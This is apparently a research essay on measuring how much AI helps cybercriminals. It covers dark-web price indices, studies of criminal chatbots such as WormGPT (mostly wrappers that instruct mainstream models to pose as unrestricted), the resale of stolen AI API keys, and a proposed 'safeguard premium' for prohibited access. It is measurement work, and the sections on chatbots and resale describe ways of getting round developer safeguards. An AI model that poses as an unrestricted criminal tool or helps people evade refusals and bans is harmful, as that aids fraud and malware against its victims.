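Much of this approach could carry over to AI. Model releases, new safeguards and waves of account bans all have dates, so researchers could test whether an independent measure of attacks changes afterwards. They would need several measures, as Christmas 2021 shows, and a list of other events that could have affected attacks at the time. In March 2026, as stronger frontier models were arriving, American, German and Canadian police seized the infrastructure of four large botnets used for denial-of-service attacks. In April, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), 21 countries took down 53 booter domains and sent warnings to more than 75,000 users. Any effect of the new models on attack numbers that spring would be hard to separate from the effects of these two operations.

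An interrupted time series is also less suited to model releases, because it works best when an event takes effect at once, as a seizure does. Criminals may take months to learn what a new model is good for, and those who rely on open-weight models have to wait for one that is good enough. A gradual increase in attacks would look like a slightly steeper trend, which analysts using this method would assume was going to happen anyway.

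The greatest obstacle is that few AI-assisted attacks leave a trace that researchers can count. They can count reflection attacks because booters send their traffic through other people's machines, which researchers can imitate. A fraudulent email written by a model goes through the same mail servers as any other, and its recipient usually can't tell who or what wrote it. Malware written with a model's help may look the same as other malware. Even if researchers could count every fraudulent email and piece of malware, they might not know how many involved AI.

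Even a good count of attacks can become inaccurate when attackers change their methods. From March 2019, the booters' own counters showed attacks growing again, while the number recorded by decoys stayed roughly flat. Collier and colleagues believe booters were moving from reflection to botnets that send traffic straight to the victim, so the decoys could not record these attacks. If AI helped attackers make a similar switch, the number of recorded attacks could fall while the real number rose.

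## Turning market listings into a price index

A price index tracks the cost of comparable goods over time. Booter prices need almost no adjustment, because a month's subscription is a similar product everywhere. Malware is harder to compare because one market might list a $5 program beside a $500 one that comes with customer support, and the mix changes constantly. To find out whether malware has become cheaper, a researcher has to compare similar products and give more weight to the ones people actually buy.

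Van Wegberg and colleagues carried out most of the steps needed to build a price index, using about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions from eight dark-web markets between 2011 and 2017. They estimated revenue instead of building an index because they wanted to know how much of cybercrime was for sale, but an index would start from the same data. The markets resembled eBay, in that sellers posted listings with prices, and buyers paid in bitcoin and left reviews.

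### From web pages to sales

Building a price index starts with copying a market's pages repeatedly, because each copy, or snapshot, shows only the listings on the site at that moment. Van Wegberg and colleagues had 161 snapshots of a market called Agora over about 14 months, but only 33 of the much larger AlphaBay over 29 months. Gaps between snapshots matter because many listings are short-lived. The median listing for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) lasted about 11 days. Most exploits would appear in monthly snapshots once or not at all, so nobody could tell whether their prices had changed.

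A single snapshot is also incomplete, because copying a large market can take days and many pages fail to load. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, estimated how much they had missed by comparing snapshots:

estimated number of reviews = *Mn* / *m*

where *M* is the number of reviews in the first snapshot, *n* is the number in a later snapshot that date from the same period, and *m* is the number in both. Suppose the first snapshot has 600 reviews, the second has 500, and 400 appear in both. The estimated total is 750, of which the two snapshots together contain 700. By an extended version of this method, one snapshot of Agora typically captured less than half of the reviews, while ten or more snapshots of a market captured around 90 per cent. The formula assumes that every review is equally likely to turn up.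 If both snapshots miss the same pages, the estimate will be too low.

Many reviews appear in more than one snapshot. Soska and Christin counted two reviews as one if they had the same text, seller, item and approximate date.

The researcher then has to sort the listings by product. Most of the listings van Wegberg and colleagues collected were for drugs, so they kept only the 19 per cent in the "digital goods" and "miscellaneous" categories. They labelled 1,500 of these by hand, added extra examples of rare products, and trained a program to classify the rest by the words in their titles and descriptions. In tests, the program classified 71 per cent of malware listings correctly and put another 14 per cent among guides and tutorials. Their figures imply an average of about $46 per sale for guides and $24 for malware, so such errors can distort a category's price. The errors could also change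 over time, because a program trained on older advertisements may sort the same goods differently if sellers start putting "AI" in every description.

One seller may use several names, and the same offer on three markets should not count as three independent prices. Soska and Christin linked names that differed only in capital letters, shared an encryption key, or appeared together in a dark-web search engine's directory of sellers. This reduced 29,258 names to 9,386 sellers and raised the median lifespan from 172 days for a name to 220 days for a seller.

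The markets did not publish complete sales records, so van Wegberg and colleagues counted each review as one sale at the price advertised when the buyer wrote it. Christin (2012) had used reviews the same way in *Traveling the Silk Road*, a study of the first successful market of this kind. The method undercounts sales if reviews are optional or if buyers leave one review for several units.

Early checks were encouraging. Accounts found on the laptop of Silk Road's operator implied about $1.2 million a year in commissions, close to Christin's estimate of $1.1 million. An Agora seller's leaked sales page showed $3,460 for one day, compared with Soska and Christin's estimate of $3,408.

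The method did much worse in a later test on another market, Hansa, whose database Dutch police seized in 2017. In *Measurement by Proxy*, Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022) compared that database with 14 snapshots they had taken of the public site. The team included Soska, Christin and van Wegberg, who were testing their own method. They found that even a decent set of snapshots could miss about 46 per cent of a market's listings, reviews and other records. They estimated Hansa's revenue at a quarter of the true figure, $50 million. The missed listings also differed from the captured ones in price and type of product, so the 2018 study's assumption that its missing data were close to random now looks doubtful.

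Hansa may be an unusually bad case, because the team took no snapshots for over a year while the market was growing. But almost half of the listings in the 2018 study came from AlphaBay, where reviews were optional, and Soska and Christin had considered its reviews too unreliable for estimating sales. For all goods on AlphaBay, van Wegberg and colleagues estimated revenue of $223 million, while American prosecutors counted $450 million in deposits. The researchers thought the prosecutors had counted some money twice.

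*Measuring Darknet Markets* (Stinenbosch, 2019), a master's thesis that also used a seized database, was more positive, finding that such methods predicted sales and revenue well. These results are compatible, since reviews can show which sellers are largest even if most sales go unreviewed. A steady undercount does little harm to an index, but if the share of sales that researchers capture rises from 25 to 50 per cent, sales will seem to double even if the true number stays the same.

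### Prices that nobody paid

A seller who runs out of stock may set an absurdly high price instead of deleting the listing, because deleting it would also delete its reviews. Researchers call this a holding price. Some holding prices exceed a million dollars, so mistaking even one for a sale could ruin an estimate.

Soska and Christin ignored prices of zero and those above $10,000. For each listing, they then dropped any price more than five times the median of the rest or less than a quarter of it. Van Wegberg and colleagues applied this rule and then checked what remained above $5,000. They found 12 listings with holding prices that had received 118 reviews. One customer had written "good product for $10", which revealed that listing's real price, and the team removed the other 11 listings. Leaving all 12 unchanged would have added at least $590,000 of false revenue.

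The same rule could delete the price changes that a study of AI is meant to detect. Suppose a seller charges $100 for a year, then starts using an AI model and cuts the price to $20. Most snapshots still have the old price, so the median is $100, and the rule throws out the new price because it is below $25. Stinenbosch describes a stricter rule from another study, which drops any price more than double the one before or after it. That rule would keep the $20 but drop the last $100 before the cut. It would be safer to inspect large changes by hand and publish the index with and without the suspicious prices.

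Buyers may also pay something other than the advertised price. Stinenbosch mentions discount codes and private listings for regular customers. Some sellers of stolen cards set the price at zero and charged for the cards under "shipping", so van Wegberg and colleagues had to leave those sales out.

### Which parts of cybercrime were for sale

After these corrections, van Wegberg and colleagues estimated total revenue from cybercrime goods at at least $15 million between 2011 and 2017. Nearly $7 million of this came from retail sales of goods such as fake documents or a handful of stolen streaming accounts. The other $8 million or so came from goods and services that criminals could use in a business.

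| Product | Listings | Revenue | Median price | Mean price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 | $14.85 | $72.42 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 | $8.72 | $51.58 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 | $7.34 | $42.14 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | $74,587 | $9.90 | $45.13 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 | $5.45 | $37.96 |
| Botnets | 125 | $46,904 | $14.73 | $106.89 |
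| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 | $5.26 | $28.64 |

Three smaller categories brought in another $30,000. Cash-out, which here includes stolen card details, accounted for 93 per cent of the business revenue.

The team started from a list of components that criminal businesses need, and found that few were fully available. They found no listings for three of them: malicious JavaScript, code that alters a bank's web page in the victim's browser, and customer support for dealing with victims. In most other categories, the goods met only part of the demand. For example, two ransomware products dominated the malware on offer, although criminals also wanted other kinds.

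Van Wegberg and colleagues contrast these small sums with an FBI estimate that ransomware made over $1 billion in 2016. They argue that if newcomers could put together a ransomware business from parts on these markets, such profits should have attracted many more buyers. They infer that some essential parts were still hard to buy. But they accept that criminals might have bought them on closed forums or by subscription, or made them in-house, so their data cannot show how much of cybercrime was for sale elsewhere.

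The small number of reviews limits what an index could detect. Malware received 2,446 reviews in about six years, or 34 a month, spread over products as different as ransomware and keyloggers. A 10 per cent fall in price would be very hard to detect. And if AI made it practical to sell something that nobody had offered before, such as customer support, the first listings would be the evidence, and there would be no earlier price to compare them with.

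### Cheap offers and fraud

Even a correctly recorded price is of little use if the seller is a ripper with nothing to deliver. In one chat channel that Herley and Florêncio discussed, 22 per cent of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every valid number passes. None of the studies they reviewed had confirmed a sale.

An asking price can be far from the value of the goods. Suppose a card number costs $3.50, a genuine one allows $35 of fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money because of the risk. Buyers then need an average return of $7 per card, which is what they get if only one card in five is genuine. Each genuine card therefore costs them an average of $17.50, five times the asking price.

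Asking prices can also be too high, because goods that nobody buys stay listed. The security company Symantec found stolen cards with asking prices totaling $163 million and estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming that criminals would steal $350 with each card. Herley and Florêncio instead assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave an estimate of $82 million.

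Their argument is strongest for the channels they studied, where cheats could change their names. The markets in the 2018 study protected buyers better. Most held payments in escrow until the buyer confirmed delivery. Sellers also had a reason to be honest, since cheating could damage their reviews and lose them repeat customers. But a market's operators can steal the money held in escrow, as Evolution's did in March 2015.

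Buyers seem to value a good reputation. *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a study of online drug markets, found that among sellers forced to start again with new ratings, an improvement of one standard deviation in a seller's rating raised prices by 12 per cent, though the effect faded as ratings recovered. This makes asking prices on such markets more believable, but it can also distort an index after police close a market, because good sellers may have to rebuild their ratings elsewhere and charge less for a while, even though their costs haven't changed.

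Test purchases are the most direct remedy, as they were for CAPTCHAs and fake accounts. *Outsourcing Cybercrime* (Van Wegberg, 2020) also includes an experiment with bitcoin laundering services. But a few purchases leave a lot of uncertainty. If eight out of ten $20 orders work, the estimated price per working item is $25, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, which would put the real price between about $21 and $45. Researchers can't ethically buy stolen cards or access to a company's network, so for those they may have to rely on seized records.

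### Mean, median and matched items

After cleaning the prices as far as possible, the researcher has to combine them. The mean is usually a bad choice for this. In the phone category above, the mean price was $45.13 and the median was $9.90. The most expensive listing cost $3,200, and removing it would lower the mean to about $33.

In this invented example, a market has five malware programs for sale in January. By February all five are cheaper, and a seller has added a sixth that is much more expensive.

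| Listing | January | February | February price / January price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $8 | 0.8 |
| B | $20 | $16 | 0.8 |
| C | $30 | $24 | 0.8 |
| D | $30 | $27 | 0.9 |
| E | $60 | $54 | 0.9 |
| F | Not on sale | $300 | None |
| Mean | $30 | $71.50 | |
| Median | $30 | $25.50 | |
| Matched-item index | 100 | 83.9 | |

The mean more than doubles, although no seller has raised a price. The median falls by 15 per cent. The matched-item index uses only the five listings on sale in both months and falls by 16.1 per cent. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the price ratios together and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of matched items:

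index = 100 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/5) = 83.9

With this kind of average, one price that doubles and another that halves cancel out. To cover a longer period, the researcher multiplies the month-to-month changes together.

A single extreme price has little effect on the median, but a change in the mix of goods can shift it. If the five January prices had stayed the same and two scammers had each advertised a worthless program for $5, the median would have dropped from $30 to $20, while the matched-item index would have stayed at 100.

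But the matched-item index can miss price drops caused by AI. Suppose newcomers use an AI model to produce equally good malware and sell it for half the usual price, while established sellers keep their prices the same and lose customers. The newcomers had no listings the month before, so their prices don't enter the index when they arrive. Buyers pay much less, but the index doesn't change. Short-lived products cause a similar problem, because only unusually durable listings last long enough to match.

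Each item's weight in the index should depend on its estimated sales, so that a listing nobody buys counts less than one with 500 sales. On the eight markets, just under 10 per cent of sellers earned 80 per cent of the revenue. A weighted index would therefore depend mainly on those sellers and on how well reviews reflected their sales.

### Adjusting for quality

A hedonic regression can use listings that appear only once. It estimates how much each feature of a product usually adds to its price, then compares prices as if the features had stayed the same. In symbols:

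log(*p*ᵢₜ) = *a* + *d*ₜ + *b*₁*x*₁ᵢₜ + *b*₂*x*₂ᵢₜ + … + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *p*ᵢₜ is the price of listing *i* in month *t*, and each *x* is a feature, such as the quantity, the length of the licence, the promise of a refund or the seller's rating. Each *b* measures what that feature adds, *a* is a constant, and *e* is the part of the price that the features and the month don't explain. The month's effect, *d*ₜ, is zero in the first month, and the index is

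100 × e^(*d*ₜ)

If *d*ₜ is −0.223, the index is 80, so a product with the same features costs 20 per cent less than in the first month.

Suppose a program still costs $100 but now comes with customer support, which normally adds 20 per cent to the price. Without support it would cost about $83, so the regression treats this as a price cut of 17 per cent. *Cannabis prices on the dark web* (2019) shows that prices on these markets do vary with product features. In 500 AlphaBay listings from about 140 sellers, cannabis was cheaper in larger quantities and more expensive when perceived quality was higher.

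The regression can adjust only for features that the researcher has recorded. If AI makes malware harder to detect but the listing doesn't mention this, the higher price will look like inflation. Adding a "made with AI" feature would cause the opposite problem, because if AI-made programs were cheaper, the regression would attribute the saving to that feature and leave it out of the month's effect.

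The researcher also has to decide whether to include a separate term for each seller. Seller terms account for lasting differences in honesty and skill, but they also mean that sellers are compared mostly with their own past prices, so newcomers who have always been cheap barely affect the index. Calculating the index both ways is useful. If prices fall only in the version without seller terms, that is probably because cheaper sellers have entered the market. Researchers could then make test purchases to find out whether these sellers are more efficient or merely dishonest.

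### What to publish with an index

Readers can't judge an index without knowing how the researcher collected the data. Cuevas and colleagues found that very few papers on dark-web markets explained how they had collected and cleaned theirs. At a minimum, researchers should publish the following:

| Information | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The markets, the snapshot dates and the estimated share of listings captured | An increase in coverage can look like an increase in trade |
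| Currency | The original currency, the exchange rate and its date | If a price stays at 0.01 bitcoin while bitcoin doubles, the dollar price doubles |
| Sample size | Listings, sellers and estimated sales for each product and month | One seller may account for most of a change |
| Verified sales | The shares of prices backed by reviews, test purchases and sales records, each given separately | A review suggests that somebody bought the product but doesn't confirm what they paid |
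| Missing periods | Dates without snapshots, and market closures | Joining the points on either side of a gap can hide a rise and fall |

Ideally, researchers would also release the listings and code, with personal details removed, so that others could try a different rule for holding prices or different weights. The *Artifact Appendix* to the Hansa study explains that the team published its snapshots and simulation code, but analysed the seized database on police premises and never kept a copy. Anyone can therefore recalculate the estimate from the public pages, but checking it against the true sales requires the Dutch police's cooperation.

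## Chatbots sold to criminals

Underground sellers have offered chatbots for crime since 2023. They advertise unrestricted models that will supposedly write malware or fraudulent emails on request, usually for a monthly fee. The fee is informative about AI uplift only if the product does something that a free or mainstream model doesn't, even though it looks like the most direct price of uplift on any market. Researchers who have examined these products have mostly found that they run on free or mainstream models.

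### A name that outlived its product

The best-known of these chatbots, WormGPT, went on sale in July 2023. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) lists its price as €109 a month. WormGPT's creator shut it down in August after heavy press coverage, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview by the security company Rapid7. Sellers now use the name for various unrestricted AI products, including a "WormGPT v4" and several Telegram bots. Rapid7 reports that these share no code with the original. Many are wrappers, programs that pass the customer's questions to someone else's model, such as Grok or Mixtral, and return the answers.

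Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The last payment arrived on 12 September, after the reported closure, and the shop's website was still online in June 2024. The number of customers is hard to estimate from these payments. The total would pay for about 240 monthly subscriptions at about $120 each, but there were only 84 payments. The 27 bitcoin payments averaged $992 and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged $27, neither of which is close to the monthly price.

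Prices in this market have not stabilized. Lin and colleagues found eight monthly subscriptions in 2023, costing from $65 to $199. They list one of these, FraudGPT, at €90, whereas Rapid7 says it cost a few hundred dollars. Antipov's August 2026 headline, *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, gave a subscription price of $8. *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (CNews, 2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month, and Rapid7 mentions professional systems that cost thousands of dollars.

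The 2023 prices of $65 to $199 and the 2026 prices of $20 to $50 are for different products, so the difference doesn't show that criminal AI became much cheaper. Following a single brand would not solve the problem. Rapid7 names six smaller brands on sale in 2026 that Lin and colleagues had tested in 2023, but five of the six original services had stopped working by March 2024. A price index that matched products by name would therefore be comparing unrelated software.

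### What buyers received in 2023

Lin and colleagues studied 212 malicious AI services, 14 of which were for sale. The other 198 were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary platforms where anyone can set up a chatbot that runs on an existing model. To find the commercial services, the team searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 AI-related terms. The search returned 13,353 listings, of which 25 advertised a chatbot for crime. One seller had posted 11 of the 25.

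The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by paying and two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received them. These were three of the four most expensive subscriptions on the list, and the other, BadGPT, performed poorly in the tests.

The team found eight underlying models across all 212 chatbots: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and two open-weight models that others had altered to remove restrictions. Criminals had not built any of these models from scratch. The researchers identified some models from source code or network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models, and it identified the correct model about 87 per cent of the time.

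To test quality, the researchers took 31 requests for malware, phishing emails and fake websites from the sellers' advertisements and submitted each one to every service three times. Software then checked whether the code compiled (could be turned into a program that runs), whether the emails were easy to read, whether the websites opened in a browser, and whether common security tools flagged the results. The table gives two of these measures for the seven services with a price in dollars.

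| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Readable emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 50% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 87% |
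| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 87% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. Three services ran on the same model, GPT-3.5, and the cheapest did best by a wide margin. They did think that prices reflected how a service was built, with those that only added instructions to a public model often costing less than those based on an altered one. This pattern is weak, though. XXXGPT only added instructions but cost $90 a month, and the team never received WormGPT, one of its two examples of a more expensive, altered model.

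The paid services were also little better than free chatbots. On average, 37 per cent of the nine paid services' code compiled, compared with 26 per cent for the free chatbots on Poe and 30 per cent for those on FlowGPT. Five of the nine paid services did worse than the FlowGPT average. The comparison slightly favours the free chatbots, because the team excluded any that gave no usable answers.

These scores are weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed. When the researchers asked for programs to exploit two known software flaws, they got 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. They also showed 83 people a mixture of real and fraudulent emails. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5 came out. On this test, which left out sender addresses and links, a fraudster who already had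 old phishing emails would have done better to reuse them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to what a wrapper around a 2026 model could write.

Lin and colleagues also compared the chatbots with ordinary malware. A worm on an underground forum cost $399, twice as much as the most expensive chatbot subscription, and they concluded that the chatbots were the more economical way to get malicious code. However, the worm was a finished product, while the chatbots produced code that often didn't compile and that customers still had to get working. A quality-adjusted comparison would add the cost of that repair work to the chatbot's price, but nobody knows how many hours it takes.

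Asking prices also stayed online after many of the products stopped working. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, but only four of the nine tested services still worked. Three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the models they ran on, and two when their websites went offline. A researcher counting listings would have recorded almost no exits from the market, even though more than half of the tested services were gone.

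### The model behind the advertisement

A leak in 2026 revealed more about one such business. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the service's source code for a study of AI and cybersecurity. According to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), the service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. The product was an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pose as an AI without restrictions. It drew its answers from public cybersecurity articles.

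The seller had also advertised automatic network scanning and the ability to generate viruses that keep changing their own code, but neither feature existed. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) adds that the service did little more than restate public material. The study found similar offers, with general-purpose models sold as specialised criminal ones for $60 to $700.

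About 5 per cent of the registered users had paid, which is more than at the booter Lizard Stresser but well below the 15 per cent at Asylum. If all 200 paying users had subscribed at the same time, at the $20 to $50 a month that CNews considers usual, the service would have earned $4,000 to $10,000 a month. That could be a decent income for one person with a rented server, and the seller didn't need to provide any uplift to earn it. The best alternative for a customer was to download a Mistral model and read the same articles, which was free and almost as good.

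This is only one service, and it may be worse than most, since a careless seller is more likely to suffer a leak. *Dark AI*, from BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, describes more ambitious tools on forums that can plan and partly automate a whole attack. Most build on open-source software for authorised security testing, and the attack is likely to fail if the operator can't interpret the output and move each stage along by hand. The price of such a tool might be some evidence of its value to a skilled intruder, but a beginner would pay the same and get much less from it.

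### From 38 posts to 1,486

Several companies have tried to measure this market by counting what people write about it. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI who now runs ransomware research at Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware. Her team covered 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets, and found that posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose 39-fold, from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026.

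Counts of posts do not measure sales, because a post may be an unanswered advertisement, a question, or a complaint about fraud. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) nevertheless presented the same figures as evidence that sales were accelerating. At the leaked service, 19 out of 20 registered users never paid. Even a sale need not lead to an attack, since those who did pay may have asked a few questions and lost interest.

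Lin and colleagues made one of the few attempts to connect these products to real attacks. They compared the chatbots' output with 71 phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages reported since November 2022, and checked whether anyone had submitted the chatbots' malware to VirusTotal, a widely used scanning service. They found no matches. This is weak evidence that the products weren't used in attacks, because a model writes something different each time and 71 emails is a tiny sample, but it also doesn't support the idea that they were behind much crime.

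Repeated advertising could account for a good part of Halcyon's increase. The February figure works out to 53 posts a day, which eleven sellers could produce by each advertising once a day in five channels. Kaiser herself described sellers who keep a website, a Telegram bot, a Telegram channel and a forum thread for the same product, so that if one goes down the others can replace it. The *Global Threat Intelligence Report* from Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, also found heavy spamming of AI offers on Telegram and similar channels. A count of distinct sellers or products would be much harder to inflate this way.

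Wider data collection could have the same effect. If every Telegram channel carried 19 relevant posts a month, a team that went from watching two channels to watching all 77 would see its monthly count rise from 38 to 1,463. Halcyon may well have watched the same channels throughout, but readers can't confirm that without the number of sources for each month. Data from more months would also help, since two months aren't enough to distinguish a lasting rise from an unusually quiet December or a busy February.

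Publicity is harder to allow for. A new model or a news story about a criminal chatbot prompts discussion and gives sellers a name to copy. In July and August 2023, when WormGPT was in the news, the number of listings Lin and colleagues found rose from two to 12. Some of those sellers were probably responding to real demand, and others to the news coverage.

Other companies' counts differ too much to be measuring the same thing. CNews' *На теневых форумах за год в пять раз выросло число предложений ИИ-инструментов* (2026) reports that the Russian company RED Security found about five times as many advertisements for AI attack and fraud tools as a year earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that Flashpoint found criminal AI toolkits in more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026. That is about 3.7 million a month, roughly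 2,500 times Halcyon's February figure. Flashpoint also found that much of the tooling had since moved to private systems, so public posts could fall even as criminals use AI more.

Security vendors benefit from alarming findings because frightened companies buy protection. Halcyon's *GhostGPT Delivers AI-Assisted Tools for Cybercriminal Operations*, an article about another of these chatbots, ends by promoting the company's own products. Halcyon's count could still be right, and vendors often have access to closed channels that academics lack. But Positive Technologies and Rapid7 also sell security products, and they describe a market full of hype and repackaged models. Their scepticism is somewhat more persuasive because it does less for their sales.

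### What the subscription pays for

A wrapper can still be worth paying for because it saves customers from installing a model, finding hardware to run it, or opening an account in their own name with a developer that monitors misuse. Rapid7 lists privacy, reduced logging and private support channels among the selling points. A familiar brand may also reassure a buyer who can't test the product first. The subscription price mostly reflects this packaging, branding and convenience, so it is weak evidence of how much more a criminal can do with the product than with a free model, or with the mainstream models that Axios reports hackers are still more likely to use.

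Someone who spends $50 on a criminal chatbot presumably expects it to be worth at least $50 more to them than the free alternatives. The price is therefore a minimum estimate of the gain they expect, but the actual gain may be smaller because buyers base their expectations on the advertisement. The leaked service's advertisement was partly false, and beginners, who have the most to gain from a model, are also the least able to recognize false claims.

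Renewals would be much better evidence, because by then the customer has used the product. If 150 of the leaked service's 200 customers had kept paying for six months, it must have been useful to them, even if it ran on an ordinary model. If only ten had, most of the others probably felt cheated or had found something better. Refund requests would help in the same way on markets that use escrow. Seized or leaked payment records could supply both figures if they identify repeat customers.

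Renewals would still not separate the value of the model from the value of anonymity. To do that, researchers would have to give comparable users the same harmless stand-in tasks and compare their results using the product, its underlying model, a free mainstream model and the tools that people used before AI. With results for several dozen products, they could add tested performance to a hedonic regression and see whether buyers pay more for chatbots that work better. Lin and colleagues' nine services are too few for this and charged in too many different ways.

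## Stolen and resold access to frontier models

Many criminal chatbots pass their customers' questions to someone else's model, so their sellers need accounts with AI developers. Other sellers offer such accounts directly, usually far below the official price. The size of the discount depends mostly on how easy the access is to steal and how many people want it, and many buyers have no plans to attack anyone. The discount is therefore not a reliable measure of how cheaply criminals can misuse frontier models.

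### Where the cheap access comes from

Some of the supply comes from malware that copies saved logins and API keys from infected computers. An API key lets a program use a model and charge the cost to the key's owner. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login security company Okta, examines data taken from 5,871 infected machines and posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data included 561 Anthropic login sessions, 164 of them unexpired, and 24 working API keys for four AI services.

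That is only one working key for every 245 machines, but a single key can be worth a lot. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) describes the theft of a key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) says such attacks have left victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. These sums are calculated at official prices, so they are weak evidence of what the thieves earned. If METR's attackers had resold all the credits at 90 per cent off, they would have made about $60,000.

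Fraudsters also register many accounts with cloud companies to collect the free credit that new customers get for trying AI models. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that pools such accounts, sends each customer's request through one of them and charges 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A $100 credit therefore brings in $5 to $15, which is profitable as long as opening an account costs less than that. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would ask some new users for identity documents. Checks like these could raise the resale price even if the model refused no more requests than before.

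A reseller can also make money from what its customers type, because their requests pass through its computers. This data is a key source of extra revenue, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which Okta cites. A reseller with that income could afford to sell access for less than it cost to obtain.

### Discounts of 40 to 97 per cent

In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* that an economy was growing around access to AI. According to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), which relays the interview, Google's researchers found dark-web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 per cent off. ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring a $200 subscription down to $6. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the developer banned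 the account.

Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports smaller discounts, with offers at 70 to 90 per cent below standard subscription prices. It also describes a page that one reseller had accidentally left open, which listed 881 users, 872 of them as active. It is very unlikely that 99 per cent of the users were really using the service, so "active" may only mean that nobody had closed their accounts. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes another marketplace, where stolen access sold at 40 to 60 per cent off.

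These discounts would put the price of a $200 subscription anywhere between $6 and $120. Differences in quality could explain much of the range. If only one $6 account in twenty worked, a working account would also cost $120. Fraud is common, and Hughes and colleagues noticed more fake offers of Claude access after January 2026. Okta warns that a reseller may advertise a frontier model and supply a cheaper one, which the customer may not notice when buying. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* mentions money-back guarantees, but buyers have to rely on the seller to honor them.

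### Who buys, and what the discount measures

Many customers want cheaper access. Hughes and colleagues found forum members who kept reaching their usage limits and were looking for cheap premium accounts. Other customers live where they can't buy access officially. Okta found that Chinese-language offers seemed to outnumber the English-language criminal ones and operate on a much larger scale, and it considers it highly probable that people in China are using these offers to get around regional restrictions. Resellers that take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details also give criminals some anonymity. But the reseller can read everything they send, so a careful criminal might pay more for a stolen account of their own.

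None of the reported discounts distinguishes between these groups. Suppose resold access costs $20 a month and the official price is $100, a discount of 80 per cent. If the developer raises its price to $200, the discount becomes 90 per cent, although nothing has changed in the underground market. A wave of malware infections could increase the discount by adding to the supply of stolen accounts, and stricter regional restrictions could reduce it by sending more ordinary users to resellers. A researcher would have to rule out these causes before attributing a change in the discount to misuse.

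The resale of open-weight models is further evidence that large discounts can be unrelated to safeguards. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a reseller offering GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, for $0.053 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), while the official service charged $1.12. The 95 per cent discount is close to the largest that Google found for frontier models, even though criminals can use GLM without evading a developer's safeguards. Some of the gap might be legitimate, since other companies can host an open-weight model for less than its developer charges.

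The discounts do matter for estimating what an attack costs. If an attacker paid 90 per cent less than the official price for AI access, an estimate based on official prices would overstate that part of the cost tenfold. Hultquist is concerned that attackers get the same computing far more cheaply than defenders, who pay full price. How much the discount helps an attacker depends on how much of the attack's total cost goes on AI.

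### A safeguard premium

To learn about safeguards from resale prices, a researcher could compare two products within the illicit market:

safeguard premium = price of reliable access for prohibited uses − price of ordinary access

Both prices should be for the same model, with the same usage limits and guarantees, and from the same kind of seller. Cheap stolen accounts then lower both prices, and the difference reflects the extra cost of using the model for prohibited work despite refusals, monitoring and bans.

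In this invented example, stolen accounts become more plentiful between January and June while the developer's safeguards improve.

| Monthly price | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Official access | $200 | $200 |
| Resold access for ordinary uses | $40 | $15 |
| Resold access for prohibited uses | $60 | $45 |
| Safeguard premium | $20 | $30 |
| Prohibited uses minus official price | −$140 | −$155 |

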